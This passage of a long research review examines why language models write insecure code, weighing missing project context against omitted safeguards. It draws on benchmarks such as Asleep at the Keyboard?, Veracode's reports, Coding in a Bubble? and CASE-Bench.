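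The human functions in Improta and colleagues' study came from projects, which complicates the comparison. In Python, the XML weakness appeared 267 times in the human functions and 6,372 times in DeepSeek's. The human programmers may have been more careful, or their functions may have relied on an XML parser set up elsewhere in the project. The scan covered only single functions, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

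Some differences between human and AI-generated code remain even when the task provides all the context. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared people and three mid-sized open models on 851 C++ programming contest problems. When the researchers ran the programs with automatic checks for memory errors and overflows, integer overflow was about eight times as common in the models' code, and one type of buffer overflow was ten times as common. Missing context can't explain that gap, because a contest problem describes the input completely and the answer is a whole program. Part of the gap arises because the human solutions were all ones the contest had accepted. But the models' programs were still about twice as likely to trigger an error after the researchers adjusted for how many tests each program passed.

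The same study shows how much a comparison depends on the tool:

| Method | Models' programs flagged | People's programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis (Cppcheck) | 33–46% | 45% |
| Checks while the program runs | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Automatic search for inputs that break the program | 56.9% | 60.1% |

Someone who used only Cppcheck would conclude that people and models write equally safe code. The third method reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs, and it allowed any input, including values that the contest rules exclude. One program that it rejected fails only if a certain input is the smallest number the computer can store, which the contest would never supply. The program relies on the contest's limits, which the tool did not apply in its search.

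Using the same scanner on two sources can also make them look alike. If the scanner has no rule for a weakness, that weakness can't appear in the results for either source, and it is hard to write a rule for a missing permission check like the one in `get_record`. The number of weakness types found in C is nearly the same for all four authors, 27 to 29, as one would expect from any large collection of code, because most of Semgrep's rules for C will match at least once in each author's 280,000 functions.

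None of these studies records whether a snippet was safe in its source setting. Hamer and colleagues and Lee and colleagues took the human code from a forum page and did not look for the program it came from, and the models' answers had no identifiable source. Weak cryptography, the most common finding in the Java study, could be outdated code or a flaw already present in the source, or it could be harmless if the program only uses the algorithm to check whether a file has changed. Similar profiles are therefore equally compatible with context mismatch and its rival explanations, and different profiles would not count against context mismatch either.

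Researchers could answer part of the question with Improta and colleagues' data, because each human function is still linked to the project it came from. They could look up the callers of a flagged function and see whether those callers already make the check that the function lacks. If so, the function would be a candidate for context mismatch.

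## Code assistants tested without a surrounding project

Unlike the functions that Improta and colleagues studied, the tasks in many security tests of code assistants don't come from real projects. Researchers write a short task, give it to a model with little or no other code, and check the answer for a weakness chosen in advance. These tests are easy to repeat on each new model.

### Copilot in 2021

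Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) ran the first systematic test of this kind in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, using GitHub Copilot, which had appeared that June. They wrote 89 scenarios, each the opening of a small program. The opening contained no weakness, but the most obvious way to continue it did. Copilot generated up to 25 continuations for each scenario, and the researchers discarded those that would not compile. About 40% of the remaining 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

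The main part of the study covered 18 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's list of the most dangerous ones, with three scenarios for each. Of the 1,084 programs Copilot generated, 477 (44%) were vulnerable, and its first suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. The rate varied from none of 18 programs in one scenario to all 24 in another, so the overall percentage depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers wrote.

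The researchers checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, either with the scanner CodeQL or by hand, and did not test whether it worked. When a program's security depended on a function it called, they assumed the function was safe. One program passed a visitor's name to a function that builds a web page, and they counted it as safe because that function might neutralise harmful text.

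Small changes to the starting code could greatly affect security. In one scenario, Copilot had to check whether a user of a web application was a moderator, and 11 of 22 programs had a password or similar secret written into the code. When Pearce and colleagues added a few lines that loaded the database password from the computer's settings and kept the request the same, only 1 of 22 programs had the flaw. They suggest that good practice in the visible code makes good practice more likely in the rest, because Copilot predicts what usually follows. Another, simpler explanation is that the first version gave no hint of where the password was, so when a program needed one to connect to the database, Copilot often made one up.

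Their comparison of database queries is weaker. They report that Copilot did worst when writing a standalone function, and suggest that it writes safer code when the code clearly belongs to a web application. The standalone function did do worst on first suggestions, but it did best when all suggestions are counted, with 12 of 25 programs vulnerable (48%), against 8 of 12 (67%) and 13 of 20 (65%) for the two web scenarios.

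### The same kind of test in 2026

The most regular test of this kind is now Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode sells code-scanning tools and has tested more than 100 models since July 2025. Each of its 80 tasks is a function with a missing piece and a comment describing what that piece should do. The tasks cover four weaknesses in four programming languages, and Veracode's own scanner checks the results. The instructions don't mention security.

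In summer 2026 the average pass rate was 56%, against 55% in the first report. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68% and Qwen3.7-max lowest at 50%. In late October Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Veracode compared this with a previous high of 68%, but a year earlier it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini (Veracode, 2025). The best score has risen by one point in a year, so most of the recent gain is in the average.

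The average hides large differences between weaknesses, which Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, sets out:

| Weakness | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (a stranger's text becomes part of a database query) | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (a stranger's text runs as code in a web page) | 15% | 18% |
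| Log injection (a stranger's text forges entries in a log file) | 12% | 12.6% |

Veracode attributes the gap to missing context. There is a safe way to write a database query that works wherever the data comes from, so a model can learn to use it every time. Whether text needs cleaning before it goes into a log depends on who supplied it, and a model that sees only one function often lacks that information. Veracode had also avoided variable names that would reveal the answer. The company calls the low scores an architectural limitation that more training data will not solve.

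The table is poor evidence for this, because its figures seem to describe mostly older models. Vonk noticed that the four October rates average about 50%, not 62%, and could not reconcile them. The summer report has the same problem, with a clearer cause. Its averages are 52% for general-purpose models and 51% for coding models, which can't combine to 56%. The 56% is the average of the 11 models on the summer leaderboard, so the other figures probably cover all the models tested over the years.

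The newest models must therefore do much better on the two hard weaknesses than the table suggests. If the October test used the same 80 tasks, a model with perfect scores on cryptography and SQL injection would still have to pass 18 of the 40 tasks on the hard weaknesses to reach 73%. The newest models were given no more of the program than their predecessors were. They may clean the text more often without information about where it came from, as a cautious programmer would.

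A July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov also checked whether the code worked. Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, commissioned and paid for it. According to *The Weather Report*, the Checkmarx page that presents the results, the researchers kept full control of the design and conclusions. The study tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Between 83% and 95% of their answers worked, but Checkmarx reports that only 24% to 36% "of that code" was secure. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, instead gives 24% to 36% as the secure share of all answers. The difference is small, since Checkmarx's wording would put the secure share of all answers between 20% and 34%.

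Kabanov used two published tests: CyberSecEval, which consists of short snippets, and SusVibes, which places the model inside a real repository. The main figures probably come from SusVibes, because Lagonsin reports 200 tasks, the number that Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* (2026) gives for SusVibes alone. If so, the models had a whole project to read and still left out the protection. In several cases a model's planning notes included the right defence, but the model wrote the vulnerable version anyway. A missing project can't be the only reason for insecure code.

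### What the request leaves out

*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests models with three kinds of request. Some are ambiguous, such as "implement a login API", which doesn't specify how to protect the passwords. Others omit where the program will run. For example, "implement a file upload service" could mean a public site, an internal tool or a service for a few trusted users. The third kind asks for something insecure, such as switching off the certificate check.

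All eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time. The rate was 66% for ambiguous requests and 52% for requests that conflicted with security. Experts assigned the final labels with the help of scanners and GPT-5. Ma and colleagues don't explain which setting the experts assumed when the request named none, though that assumption can determine whether code for a file upload service is labeled vulnerable.

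Suppose a model answers the upload request with this function:

```
def save_file(name, data):
    with open("uploads/" + name, "wb") as f:
        f.write(data)
```

Here are three places where it could end up:

| | Private script | Internal company tool | Public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the name and the contents | The person running it | Any employee | Anyone |
| What a name that leads out of the folder can do | Overwrite a file its owner could overwrite anyway | Overwrite colleagues' files or part of the tool | Replace part of the website's own program |
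| What a huge file can do | Fill the owner's disk | Stop the tool for everyone | Stop the website, as often as a stranger likes |
| Is the function acceptable? | Yes | Only if the company trusts all its staff and their computers | No |

Someone who uses the function to sort their own photos has no reason to change it, as long as they choose the file names. If the script saves e-mail attachments under their original names, a stranger chooses the names and the first column no longer applies.

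The model could protect against the worst case without being asked. Removing any folder from the file name would make the website much safer, but it would break a photo script that saves into a folder for each year. A size limit would protect the server but reject the owner's long videos. No change inside the function could control who may upload because, like `get_record`, it doesn't receive the user's identity. The model could also ask where the code will run, or state its assumption next to the code, but neither would improve its score on tests that grade only the code.

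The vulnerability in this three-line function would be a context mismatch if a developer wrote it for their own photos and later connected it to a website, but an omitted safeguard if a model wrote it in answer to a request for a website's upload service.

### Flaws that a solver confirmed

*Broken by Default* seems to offer firmer evidence than scanners do, because it reports mathematical proofs. Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux gave seven models 500 requests each, such as writing a C function that reads a list of numbers from a file. All seven, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, are older or smaller than today's leading models. The checking tool, made by the company Blain and Noiseux founded, flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 answers and produced proofs for 1,055 findings.

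The proofs come from Z3, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions. The typical finding is a line that reserves memory for *n* four-byte integers. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2³², or about 4.3 billion, so Z3 looks for an *n* that makes 4 × *n* wrap around. One example is *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, where the product is 2³² + 4 and wraps around to 4, so the program reserves room for one integer and then tries to store more than a billion.

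The arithmetic is correct, but Z3 could choose any *n*. In effect, the proof assumes a caller that passes on any number a stranger supplies. If the caller never asks for more than a hundred numbers, the line is safe. The proof also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but on a 64-bit computer C normally does this multiplication in 64 bits, where the result doesn't wrap around for this *n*. The 1,055 proofs therefore show that a dangerous setting exists, as with the cURL bug report that was correct only for an invented supplier of text.

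Blain and Noiseux also attacked seven of the programs, and six attacks worked. One of these returned every record in a test database. The seventh attack used an archive containing a file name that points outside its folder, and it failed because the Python version in use refuses such names. They still count that program as vulnerable, although the environment they ran it in supplied the missing check.

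They also told the models to return complete code without commentary, so a model could not add that *n* must be small.

In a smaller experiment, the models reviewed their own code and identified 70 of 89 programs with a proven flaw (79%) as vulnerable. This suggests that the models could often detect the problem but did not avoid it while writing, much like the planning notes in Kabanov's study. But the models reviewed only vulnerable programs, and Cichoń and Dmitruk found that many models give a vulnerable function and its repaired version the same verdict, so some of the 70 may reflect a tendency to call any code vulnerable.

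### Safeguards that nobody requested

The evidence for omitted safeguards is good. In C, a request for memory can fail, and a careful program checks for this before using the memory. In three of Pearce and colleagues' scenarios, the prompt did not mention this check, and 58 of the 66 resulting programs were vulnerable. The password scenario also fits, since the flaw nearly disappeared once the visible code showed where the password came from.

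Context mismatch doesn't explain some of the failures, because the request called for protection. One scenario asked for C code that would safely list the contents of a folder named by the user, and all 21 programs were vulnerable. Another asked for Python code to unpack an archive safely, and all seven programs were vulnerable. The ambiguous prompt that Ma and colleagues give as an example also seems to ask for secure code in general terms. In *Broken by Default*, adding a security instruction lowered the vulnerability rate by only four points. In these cases the models either lacked the knowledge to write the right protection or failed to apply it.

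None of these tests can detect context mismatch, because an answer to an invented task has no source setting. The researchers also left out many of the weaknesses that depend most on the surrounding program. Pearce and colleagues excluded flaws that can't be recognised from a single file. Veracode excluded unsafe file paths because a model can't determine which paths are legitimate in a particular application.

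One of the Copilot programs nevertheless shows how a mismatch could begin. The C code given to Copilot generated three random numbers, which Copilot had to convert to text. Its first suggestion reserved 32 characters for each number. Pearce and colleagues labelled it vulnerable because a number of that type can need 48. But these numbers came from C's standard random function, which on ordinary computers returns at most ten digits, so the text never exceeds 17 characters. The suggestion was safe in the program it was written for, but the same lines could cause a memory error if somebody copied them into a program that takes its numbers from an untrusted source.

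## Language models adapting code written for another program

Moving the Copilot suggestion into another program could have made it dangerous, but that study didn't test this. *Coding in a Bubble?*, a study from January 2026, tests how language models adapt code to a different program. The researchers gave models code that was reasonable by itself, along with the program it had to fit, and checked whether the models noticed where the two conflicted. They used ordinary bugs and deliberately left out security, so the study tests how context mismatch works but not how many vulnerabilities it causes.

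### A plus sign among bit flags

In the study's main example, a developer called Alice needs a method that switches on a status. Her program stores all the statuses in one number and uses each binary digit as an on/off switch, or bit flag. The first status is 1 (binary 001), the second is 2 (010), and the value 3 (011) means that both are on. Alice asks a search engine or an AI assistant how to combine two status values and gets code that adds them. In simplified form, her program then contains this:

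```
def has(states, flag):
    return (states & flag) == flag

def add(states, flag):
    return states + flag
```

This passes a quick test, because 1 + 2 is 3. But if the program switches on the first status when it is already on, 1 + 1 gives 2, which turns the first status off and the second one on. The correct operator is `|`, which sets a binary digit to 1 if it is 1 in either number, so `1 | 1` is still 1. The `has` function shows that the number is a set of switches, because `&` compares individual binary digits.

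All four models in the study kept the incorrect plus sign, and GPT-4o gave it a probability of 100%. GPT-4o filled in the correct operator when the plus sign was replaced with a blank. It also corrected a minus sign, which makes no sense in a method that combines statuses. The plus sign was harder to recognize as a mistake because it suits a method called `add`.

Alice's bug is not a security flaw, but the same mistake could be one. If the statuses were permissions, with 1 for reading and 2 for writing, granting somebody read access twice would give them write access.

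### Making 3,683 pieces of mismatched code

Mondal and colleagues had looked for bugs of this kind in the histories of real projects. Testing a model requires many cases with known answers, so the researchers built them from ClassEval, a published set of Python classes (groups of related methods) with descriptions and tests.

The researchers took 410 correct methods and hid small parts of them, such as an operator, a condition or a call to another function. Four models filled the gaps using only a description of the method, without seeing the rest of the class. The researchers also replaced descriptive names such as `state` with neutral ones such as `var_0`, so that the models could not just recall the published solution.

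They put each completed method back into its class, ran the tests, and kept the method only if it failed and differed from the correct solution at the hidden place. This left 3,683 pieces of code containing 6,665 bugs, although the paper sometimes gives 3,683 as the number of bugs.

None of the benchmark's code had ever worked in another program, so strictly speaking it has no source setting. The benchmark therefore resembles pasting a chatbot's answer into a project more than moving a function out of an old one. Two reviewers checked a sample of 348 pieces and found that 91% were plausible for the description and had the bug in the intended place. Thirty of the 348 had a bug that would be wrong in any program.

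### What the models noticed

Each model then received the requirement, the mismatched code and the rest of the class, and had to adapt the code. The researchers chose four kinds of adaptation after reviewing earlier work on code reuse. The ranges below run from the weakest to the strongest of the four models.

| Kind of adaptation | Example of a mismatch | Tasks passed | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
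| Inputs and outputs | The returned text lacks a semicolon that similar methods include | 68–69% | 66–68% |
| Internal logic | A condition checks for zero, but the class signals the special case with an empty value | 35–37% | 26–27% |
| Names | In a Snake game, the code moves the snake without calling the existing method that also updates the score | 68–70% | 62–64% |
| Libraries | The code saves cookies line by line, but the class loads them in the JSON format | 49–57% | 52–57% |
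| All | | 54–56% | 52% |

Kimi-K2 did best overall, passing 55.93% of tasks and resolving 52.47% of bugs. Qwen3-Coder-Plus had the highest resolution rate for internal logic, at 27.24%. A bug counted as resolved only if the repaired part matched the reference solution exactly, so correct but different repairs did not count. The pass rate is a fairer measure, and it was also much lower for internal logic.

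The researchers also tested whether the mismatched code itself lowered the models' performance. Each model passed 53–56% of tasks when the code contained bugs that model had generated, and 69–72% when blanks replaced the bugs. The models thus did worse with a plausible wrong answer than with no answer. But a blank also shows the model where to make a change, so the researchers ran a second comparison with ordinary bugs in the same places.

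One of these cases came from a game that needs exactly four random numbers. The mismatched version generated five numbers and checked for five, so it was internally consistent but broke the rules of the game. The version with an ordinary bug generated three numbers but checked for five, contradicting itself. The models fixed the ordinary bug but missed the mismatch. Across all the matched cases, they passed 51–57% of tasks with ordinary bugs and 47–52% with mismatched code. The gap for each model was only four to six percentage points, but it was much larger when measured by exact repairs.

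The models had copied the bug unchanged in nearly 60% of a sample of 1,250 failures, giving the wrong code an average probability of 0.983. The researchers then asked for explanations alongside the code and read 50 of the answers. In 49, the model had not noticed the bug. In the other, it found and fixed the bug, which the researchers attribute to the reasoning that the explanation required.

This suggests that newer models might do better. The four models tested date from November 2024 to July 2025. The researchers chose models whose probabilities they could see, which excluded many that reason at length before answering. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2026.

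The benchmark also left out any code that calls the method, to make the task realistic, so the clues to each bug were elsewhere in the class or in the requirement. With `get_record`, the important fact is whether the caller has checked the user's permission, and a model that did well on this benchmark could still miss that.

### Adaptations that developers really made

*AdaptEval* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested six models on 164 cases in which developers had copied Python code from Stack Overflow into a GitHub project and changed it to fit. The models solved 34–59% of the tasks when the instructions described every necessary change. When the instructions gave only the overall goal, the best model solved 21%. Adding the relevant code from the project helped by at most seven percentage points, so access to the surrounding code was not enough for the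 models to work out what to change.

Programmers usually write a safeguard by inserting a condition. GPT-4o inserted conditions correctly in about 62% of 31 cases, even with exact instructions, and it added correct error handling in 38% of 11 cases. Most of these cases did not involve security checks, but a model that struggles to add a condition on request may also struggle to add a permission check.

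For 142 of the 164 tasks, the project had no unit tests (small automated checks of single functions) for the adapted code, so the researchers wrote their own. A failed adaptation could have gone unnoticed in most of these projects.

### Are vulnerabilities inherent in the code?

The literature review for *Coding in a Bubble?* found three works about vulnerabilities that spread through code reuse. The researchers left these vulnerabilities out of their benchmark because they consider them "generally context-agnostic", meaning that the flaw is in the code before anyone moves it. If they are right, context mismatch causes many ordinary bugs but few security holes.

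Much of the evidence from copied code supports them, including the encryption keys published on web pages and the 2010 file server. The exclusion also fits their method, which keeps code only if it fails the target's tests. Vulnerable code often passes such tests because the tests rarely include an attack.

Creed, a tool built by Liu and Böhme, provides further support. It has a language model read a single function without the rest of the program, infer what the programmer believed and work out when that belief would be wrong. For 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities, at least one of Creed's findings matched the known flaw.

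One example is a sign-in function in a program called PolarLearn. It returns the same error for an unknown account as for a wrong password, so that strangers cannot find out who has an account. But it hashes the entered password only if the account exists. Hashing takes time, so an attacker can tell the two cases apart by how long the function takes to respond. Strangers have to be able to call a sign-in function, so the code would have this flaw in almost any program.

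However, Creed produced about eight findings for every vulnerability it matched. Some of the unmatched findings may be real flaws that nobody has reported, but others may describe conditions that the calling code already rules out.

Risse and colleagues describe a distinction from research on static analysis between manifest bugs, which a tool can report without assuming anything about the calling code, and latent bugs, which depend on what the caller does. The claim that vulnerabilities are context-agnostic amounts to saying that most of them are manifest. Risse and colleagues found that nobody could identify the real vulnerabilities in their sample from the function alone, which counts against this claim. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) gives similar examples, including a flaw that appears only when one considers how parts of the program run at the same time. It also reports that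 giving a model more of the surrounding code does not by itself solve the problem.

The study of Android apps by Fischer and colleagues, one of the three works in the literature review, classifies some encryption code as insecure only in certain settings. Leaving vulnerabilities out of the benchmark was reasonable, but the reason given is too broad. Many copied flaws are inherent in the code, while others, such as the permission version of Alice's bug, appear only when the code is put into a particular program.

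This disagreement also affects how far one can trust code with a good record. Songpetchmongkol, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Battle-tested Code*, review 27 methods of automated software transplantation, in which a tool takes a feature from one program and fits it into another. They argue that code which has survived years of use is more reliable than newly generated code. That record is a good reason to trust the code anywhere if flaws are inherent, since many of them will have come to light, but if flaws depend on the setting, the record only covers the program in which the code was used. For example, software with a good record on Ariane 4 failed on Ariane 5.

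Songpetchmongkol and colleagues acknowledge that every component carries implicit assumptions about its original setting. But transplantation usually ends with a check that the new feature works and the old ones still do. If someone transplanted `get_record` without its permission check, the code would still pass.

### Showing models 200 vulnerable functions

If vulnerabilities are inherent in code and models spread them by imitation, a model that has just read a vulnerable function should write more vulnerable code. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SoK*, a survey of security problems in AI coding. They used the vulnerable and repaired versions of 200 functions from the BigVul dataset, covering 75 types of weakness.

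Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received one version or the other and then had to write a function in the same style that solved a different problem, without copying the logic. A language model judged whether the new function reproduced the flaw, meaning that it had the same type of weakness as the original.

The judge found the weakness in 48.7% of functions written after a vulnerable example and in 45.4% of those written after a repaired one. The largest gap for any model was 5.5 points, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. Results were similar with other wordings of the request, including one with an instruction to follow every pattern in the example.

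Wu and colleagues conclude that these weaknesses come from habits the models learned in training, and that one secure example does not change them. This is plausible, but the repaired versions may have failed to help for simpler reasons. The models were not told in the request that the code had been repaired or what had been wrong with it. Many repairs also consist of one or two added checks, which a function for a different problem may not need.

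Wrong labels in the dataset may also have made the experiment understate any real effect. Of the BigVul functions that Risse and colleagues checked, only 39% really were the source of a flaw. Developers had changed most of the others only to match a repair elsewhere or for unrelated reasons. Neither version of such a function contains the flaw, so it should make little difference which one the model sees. The size of this problem depends on whether the sample of 200 had a similar share of wrong labels.

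The experiment also had only 200 functions in each group, so a true gap of less than about ten points would usually not reach significance. All six models did slightly worse after the vulnerable version. The counts in the paper's text imply an average gap of about eight points, but the gap in its table is 3.3 points.

The 45% rate after repaired code is also hard to interpret. The judge was told which weakness to look for and saw only the new function, without its callers, so it may have answered yes too readily. The experiment also had no group that wrote code without an example, so it can't show how often the models would have made these mistakes anyway.

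The result is compatible with the copying in *Coding in a Bubble?*, where the models had to use the code they received. Wu and colleagues told the models to write something else, so their experiment provides little evidence about a model editing a project that already contains vulnerable code.

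## CASE-Bench: varying what a model sees of a project

A model editing a real project can read the surrounding code. Some of that code may protect the program, and some may contain the flaw the model should avoid. The 200-function experiment did not show how much either kind matters inside a project. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) had models work in real projects, kept the task and tests the same, and changed only the project code the models could see.

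The CASE-Bench tasks are the closest thing to a controlled test of the idea that insecure code comes from missing context. They can measure how much security improves when a model sees the protections its new code depends on. They don't move code from one program to another, so they can't show that any code used to be safe somewhere else.

### 145 gaps in real projects

Each task starts from a real vulnerability with a CVE number. The researchers took the version of the project from just before the flaw was fixed and removed the code that the fix changed. Half of the removed pieces are ten lines or shorter, and the longest has 1,207 lines. A model receives the file with the gap, a description of what the missing code should do and, depending on the condition, other code from the project. The description mentions no attack or defence, and the model is not told that the task concerns security.

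The 145 tasks come from 144 CVEs in 51 open-source projects and cover seven programming languages and 28 types of weakness. Ten security experts built them from a list of 1,236 vulnerabilities. They dropped many of these, mostly because an old version of a project no longer built or a published attack no longer worked.

The researchers put each answer into the project, built the project and ran functional tests written by experts. If the code passed, they ran the known attack against it. This exploit test checks for an effect of the attack, such as a memory error or an action the user had no permission for, so a secure solution passes even if it looks nothing like the developers' fix. Code that passes the functional tests but fails the exploit test is "correct but exploitable".

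In all 145 tasks, the tests correctly showed that the original code worked but was vulnerable to the attack, and that the repaired code worked and resisted it. A reviewer who had not seen the repair also wrote a secure solution for each task, and 143 of these passed. A model can't score well by writing code that refuses every request, because such code fails the functional tests.

Two experts then marked the project code that matters for each flaw. Their "safeguards" include code that states or enforces a security rule. Insecure exemplars, which exist in 74 tasks, handle the same untrusted input without protection, and an attacker can exploit them in the same way. The experts also judged what a programmer would have to read to work out the security requirement. For 38 tasks, the description and the file with the gap were enough. For 99 (68%), the programmer would also need code from elsewhere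 in the project, and for the other eight even that would not be enough.

### An image reader that lacks a zero check

One task comes from libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. A GIF file states its own width and height, and a file with a width of zero could make the program divide by zero. The project's other image readers reject such files, but its GIF reader did not. In simplified form, a safe reader looks like this:

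```
width = read_number(file)
height = read_number(file)
if width == 0 or height == 0:
    stop("the image is empty")
```

The task description asks for code that reads the image's dimensions but doesn't mention that they may be zero. When given four different selections of project code, none of which checked for zero dimensions, GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed the functional tests but failed on a zero-width GIF in every run. A fifth selection included the project's reader for Targa, another image format, which does check for zero. GPT-5.4 reproduced the check, and its code was secure in every run.

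The method behind the fifth selection searched for code similar to the code around the gap. It happened to find a reader with the check, but it could equally have found one without it.

I would class the insecure version as an omitted safeguard. The reader is the first code to get the dimensions, so no caller would normally have checked them, and the request didn't require a check.

### More project code, more working code

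Most projects are too large to show to a model in full, so coding tools select parts of them. Yu and colleagues rebuilt 11 selection methods from published research and popular tools. Most look for code that resembles the gap or that the file imports. Each could add at most 8,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The researchers also tested two methods designed for security and six controls.

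Six models from five developers attempted every task three times under each of these 19 conditions, producing 49,590 answers. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows the main results for all six together.

| What the model saw besides the description | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the file with the gap | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
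| The file and a reminder to write secure code | 55.1% | 13.9% | 41.2% |
| The file and about 118,000 tokens of the project | 60.9% | 12.1% | 48.8% |
| The file and code selected by ProCC-Multi, the ordinary method with the most working code | 65.1% | 14.9% | 50.2% |
| The file and code selected by Claude Code, the ordinary method with the most secure code | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% |
| The file and general security advice (CodeGuarder) | 58.8% | 16.8% | 42.0% |
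| The file and the path from untrusted input to a risky operation | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| The file and the security code marked by the experts | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% |

The ordinary methods mainly helped models write working code. ProCC-Multi raised the share of working answers by 8.2 percentage points, but 72% of that gain was exploitable code. None of the 11 ordinary methods differed significantly in security from showing the file alone, and four scored slightly lower. Adding 118,000 tokens of the project also made no difference to security.

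The reminder to write secure code added 1.3 points, but slightly fewer answers worked because some now rejected harmless input. Security code from an unrelated project, which the researchers used as a placebo, added 0.3 points. Mentioning security alone therefore had little effect.

With the file alone, 78% of the working answers were exploitable. With the code marked by the experts, 60% were, so the share of secure answers almost doubled. Missing context is therefore a cause of insecure code, but it can't be the main cause of these failures, since most of the working answers were still exploitable when the model saw the right code.

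### Selecting code for its protection

Only one selection method had a significant effect on security. It follows the path from untrusted input (the source), such as a web form, to a risky operation (the sink), such as a command that changes the database. A static analysis tool looks for paths that run through the gap, and the method selects the code on those paths, along with the conditions that decide whether a request may continue. If the tool finds no path, the method adds nothing. Without anyone marking the code by hand, the method gained 5.5 points, compared with 12.2 for the experts' code.

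CodeGuarder takes its advice from databases of past vulnerabilities in other software. It added 4.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Which method works better depends on the type of weakness. This table gives the share of answers that work and are secure, leaving out 13 tasks with other weaknesses:

| Weakness | Tasks | File alone | Best ordinary method | CodeGuarder | Source to sink | Experts' code |
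|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 65 | 16.2% | 21.4% | 21.8% | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| Injection | 42 | 13.4% | 16.8% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 28.0% |
| Access control | 25 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% | 17.6% |

Context mismatch should matter most for access control, because a permission rule belongs to one project and a model that hasn't seen the rule can only guess. General advice helps more with checking that data fits into a block of memory, since that check looks much the same in every program. Without context, models did worst on access control tasks, and these tasks also showed the largest relative improvement when context was added. Still, more than four in five answers to them failed even with the experts' code.

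### A permission rule in OpenEMR

One task from OpenEMR, an open-source program for managing medical records, closely resembles the invented `get_record`. The program has a page where staff can amend a patient's record. Before the fix, any logged-in user could use the page, even without permission to make amendments.

The right permission appears only in another file, where it controls access to a panel on the patient's page. If staff could reach the amendment page only through that panel, the page would not need its own check, just as `get_record` needed none behind the administrator's menu. The file with the missing check does check a different permission, but this affects only how the form appears. Two neighbouring pages have no permission check at all.

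| What the models saw | Secure answers out of 18 |
|---|---|
| The file alone | 0 |
| General security advice | 1 |
| Code selected by Claude Code | 3 |
| The path from source to sink | 6 |
| The experts' code | 12 |

No ordinary method produced more than three secure answers, because the neighbouring pages, which lack the permission check, resemble the gap more than the patient's page does. Claude Code selected the file with the rule but ranked it behind those pages. With general advice, models often checked only that the user had logged in, which did not stop the attacker, who was also logged in. Others required administrator rights, which locked out the clinician in the functional tests. In four of the six failures with the experts' code, the model checked the right permission, but only after the program had processed the request.

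The researchers picked this case because the conditions differed more on it than on any other access-control task, so gains are usually smaller. The page was also unsafe in its own project, and nobody had moved it from a safer one. Its programmer may have relied on the panel to keep unauthorized people out, but that assumption was wrong even there. The case illustrates how a safeguard in another file goes missing, but it isn't context mismatch in the strict sense.

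### Adding and removing one piece of code

To find out which parts of the context matter, the researchers took three of the models and changed one element at a time:

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Remove a function that does the risky operation safely | Secure answers −8.1 |
| Remove code that validates the input | Secure answers −6.7 |
| Remove the code that states the rule | Secure answers −5.2 (access control: −11.3) |
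| Remove the code that shows what callers must guarantee | Secure answers −3.9 |
| Add the missing safeguards to the best ordinary selection | Secure answers +5.9 |
| Insert one insecure exemplar beside the safeguards | Correct but exploitable answers +6.3 |
| Insert irrelevant code of the same length instead | Correct but exploitable answers +0.6 |

Replacing a safeguard with irrelevant code of the same length lowered security almost as much as removing it, so the effect comes from what the safeguard contains. Where models no longer gave a secure answer, between 56% and 62% of the new answers were exploitable and the rest did not work, so part of the effect has nothing to do with security.

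Removing information about what callers must guarantee had the smallest effect, although this information is the most closely tied to context mismatch. The small effect doesn't show that this information is the least important, because each change applied only to the tasks that contained the kind of code being changed.

The exemplar result is evidence that flaws already in the source code spread by imitation. Models wrote more exploitable code when they saw one vulnerable piece of code, even though they could also see the correct protection.

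Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, independently found the same effect with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They built 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects. The two tasks in a pair were identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. On average, the share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower with the insecure version. This gap combines the help from a good example with the harm from a bad one, which Yu and colleagues had measured separately.

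In a milder test, agents added a new web application to a folder that already held unrelated ones. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by only 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no existing applications. Imitation seems to depend on how closely the existing code matches the task. The 200-function experiment, in which the requested function solved a different problem, found no significant effect.

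Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain their vulnerable code, and in 76.5% of cases the agents pointed to another place in the project. When asked to review the code instead, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A model's account of its own choices may be wrong, but together with the experiment these answers make imitation a likely cause.

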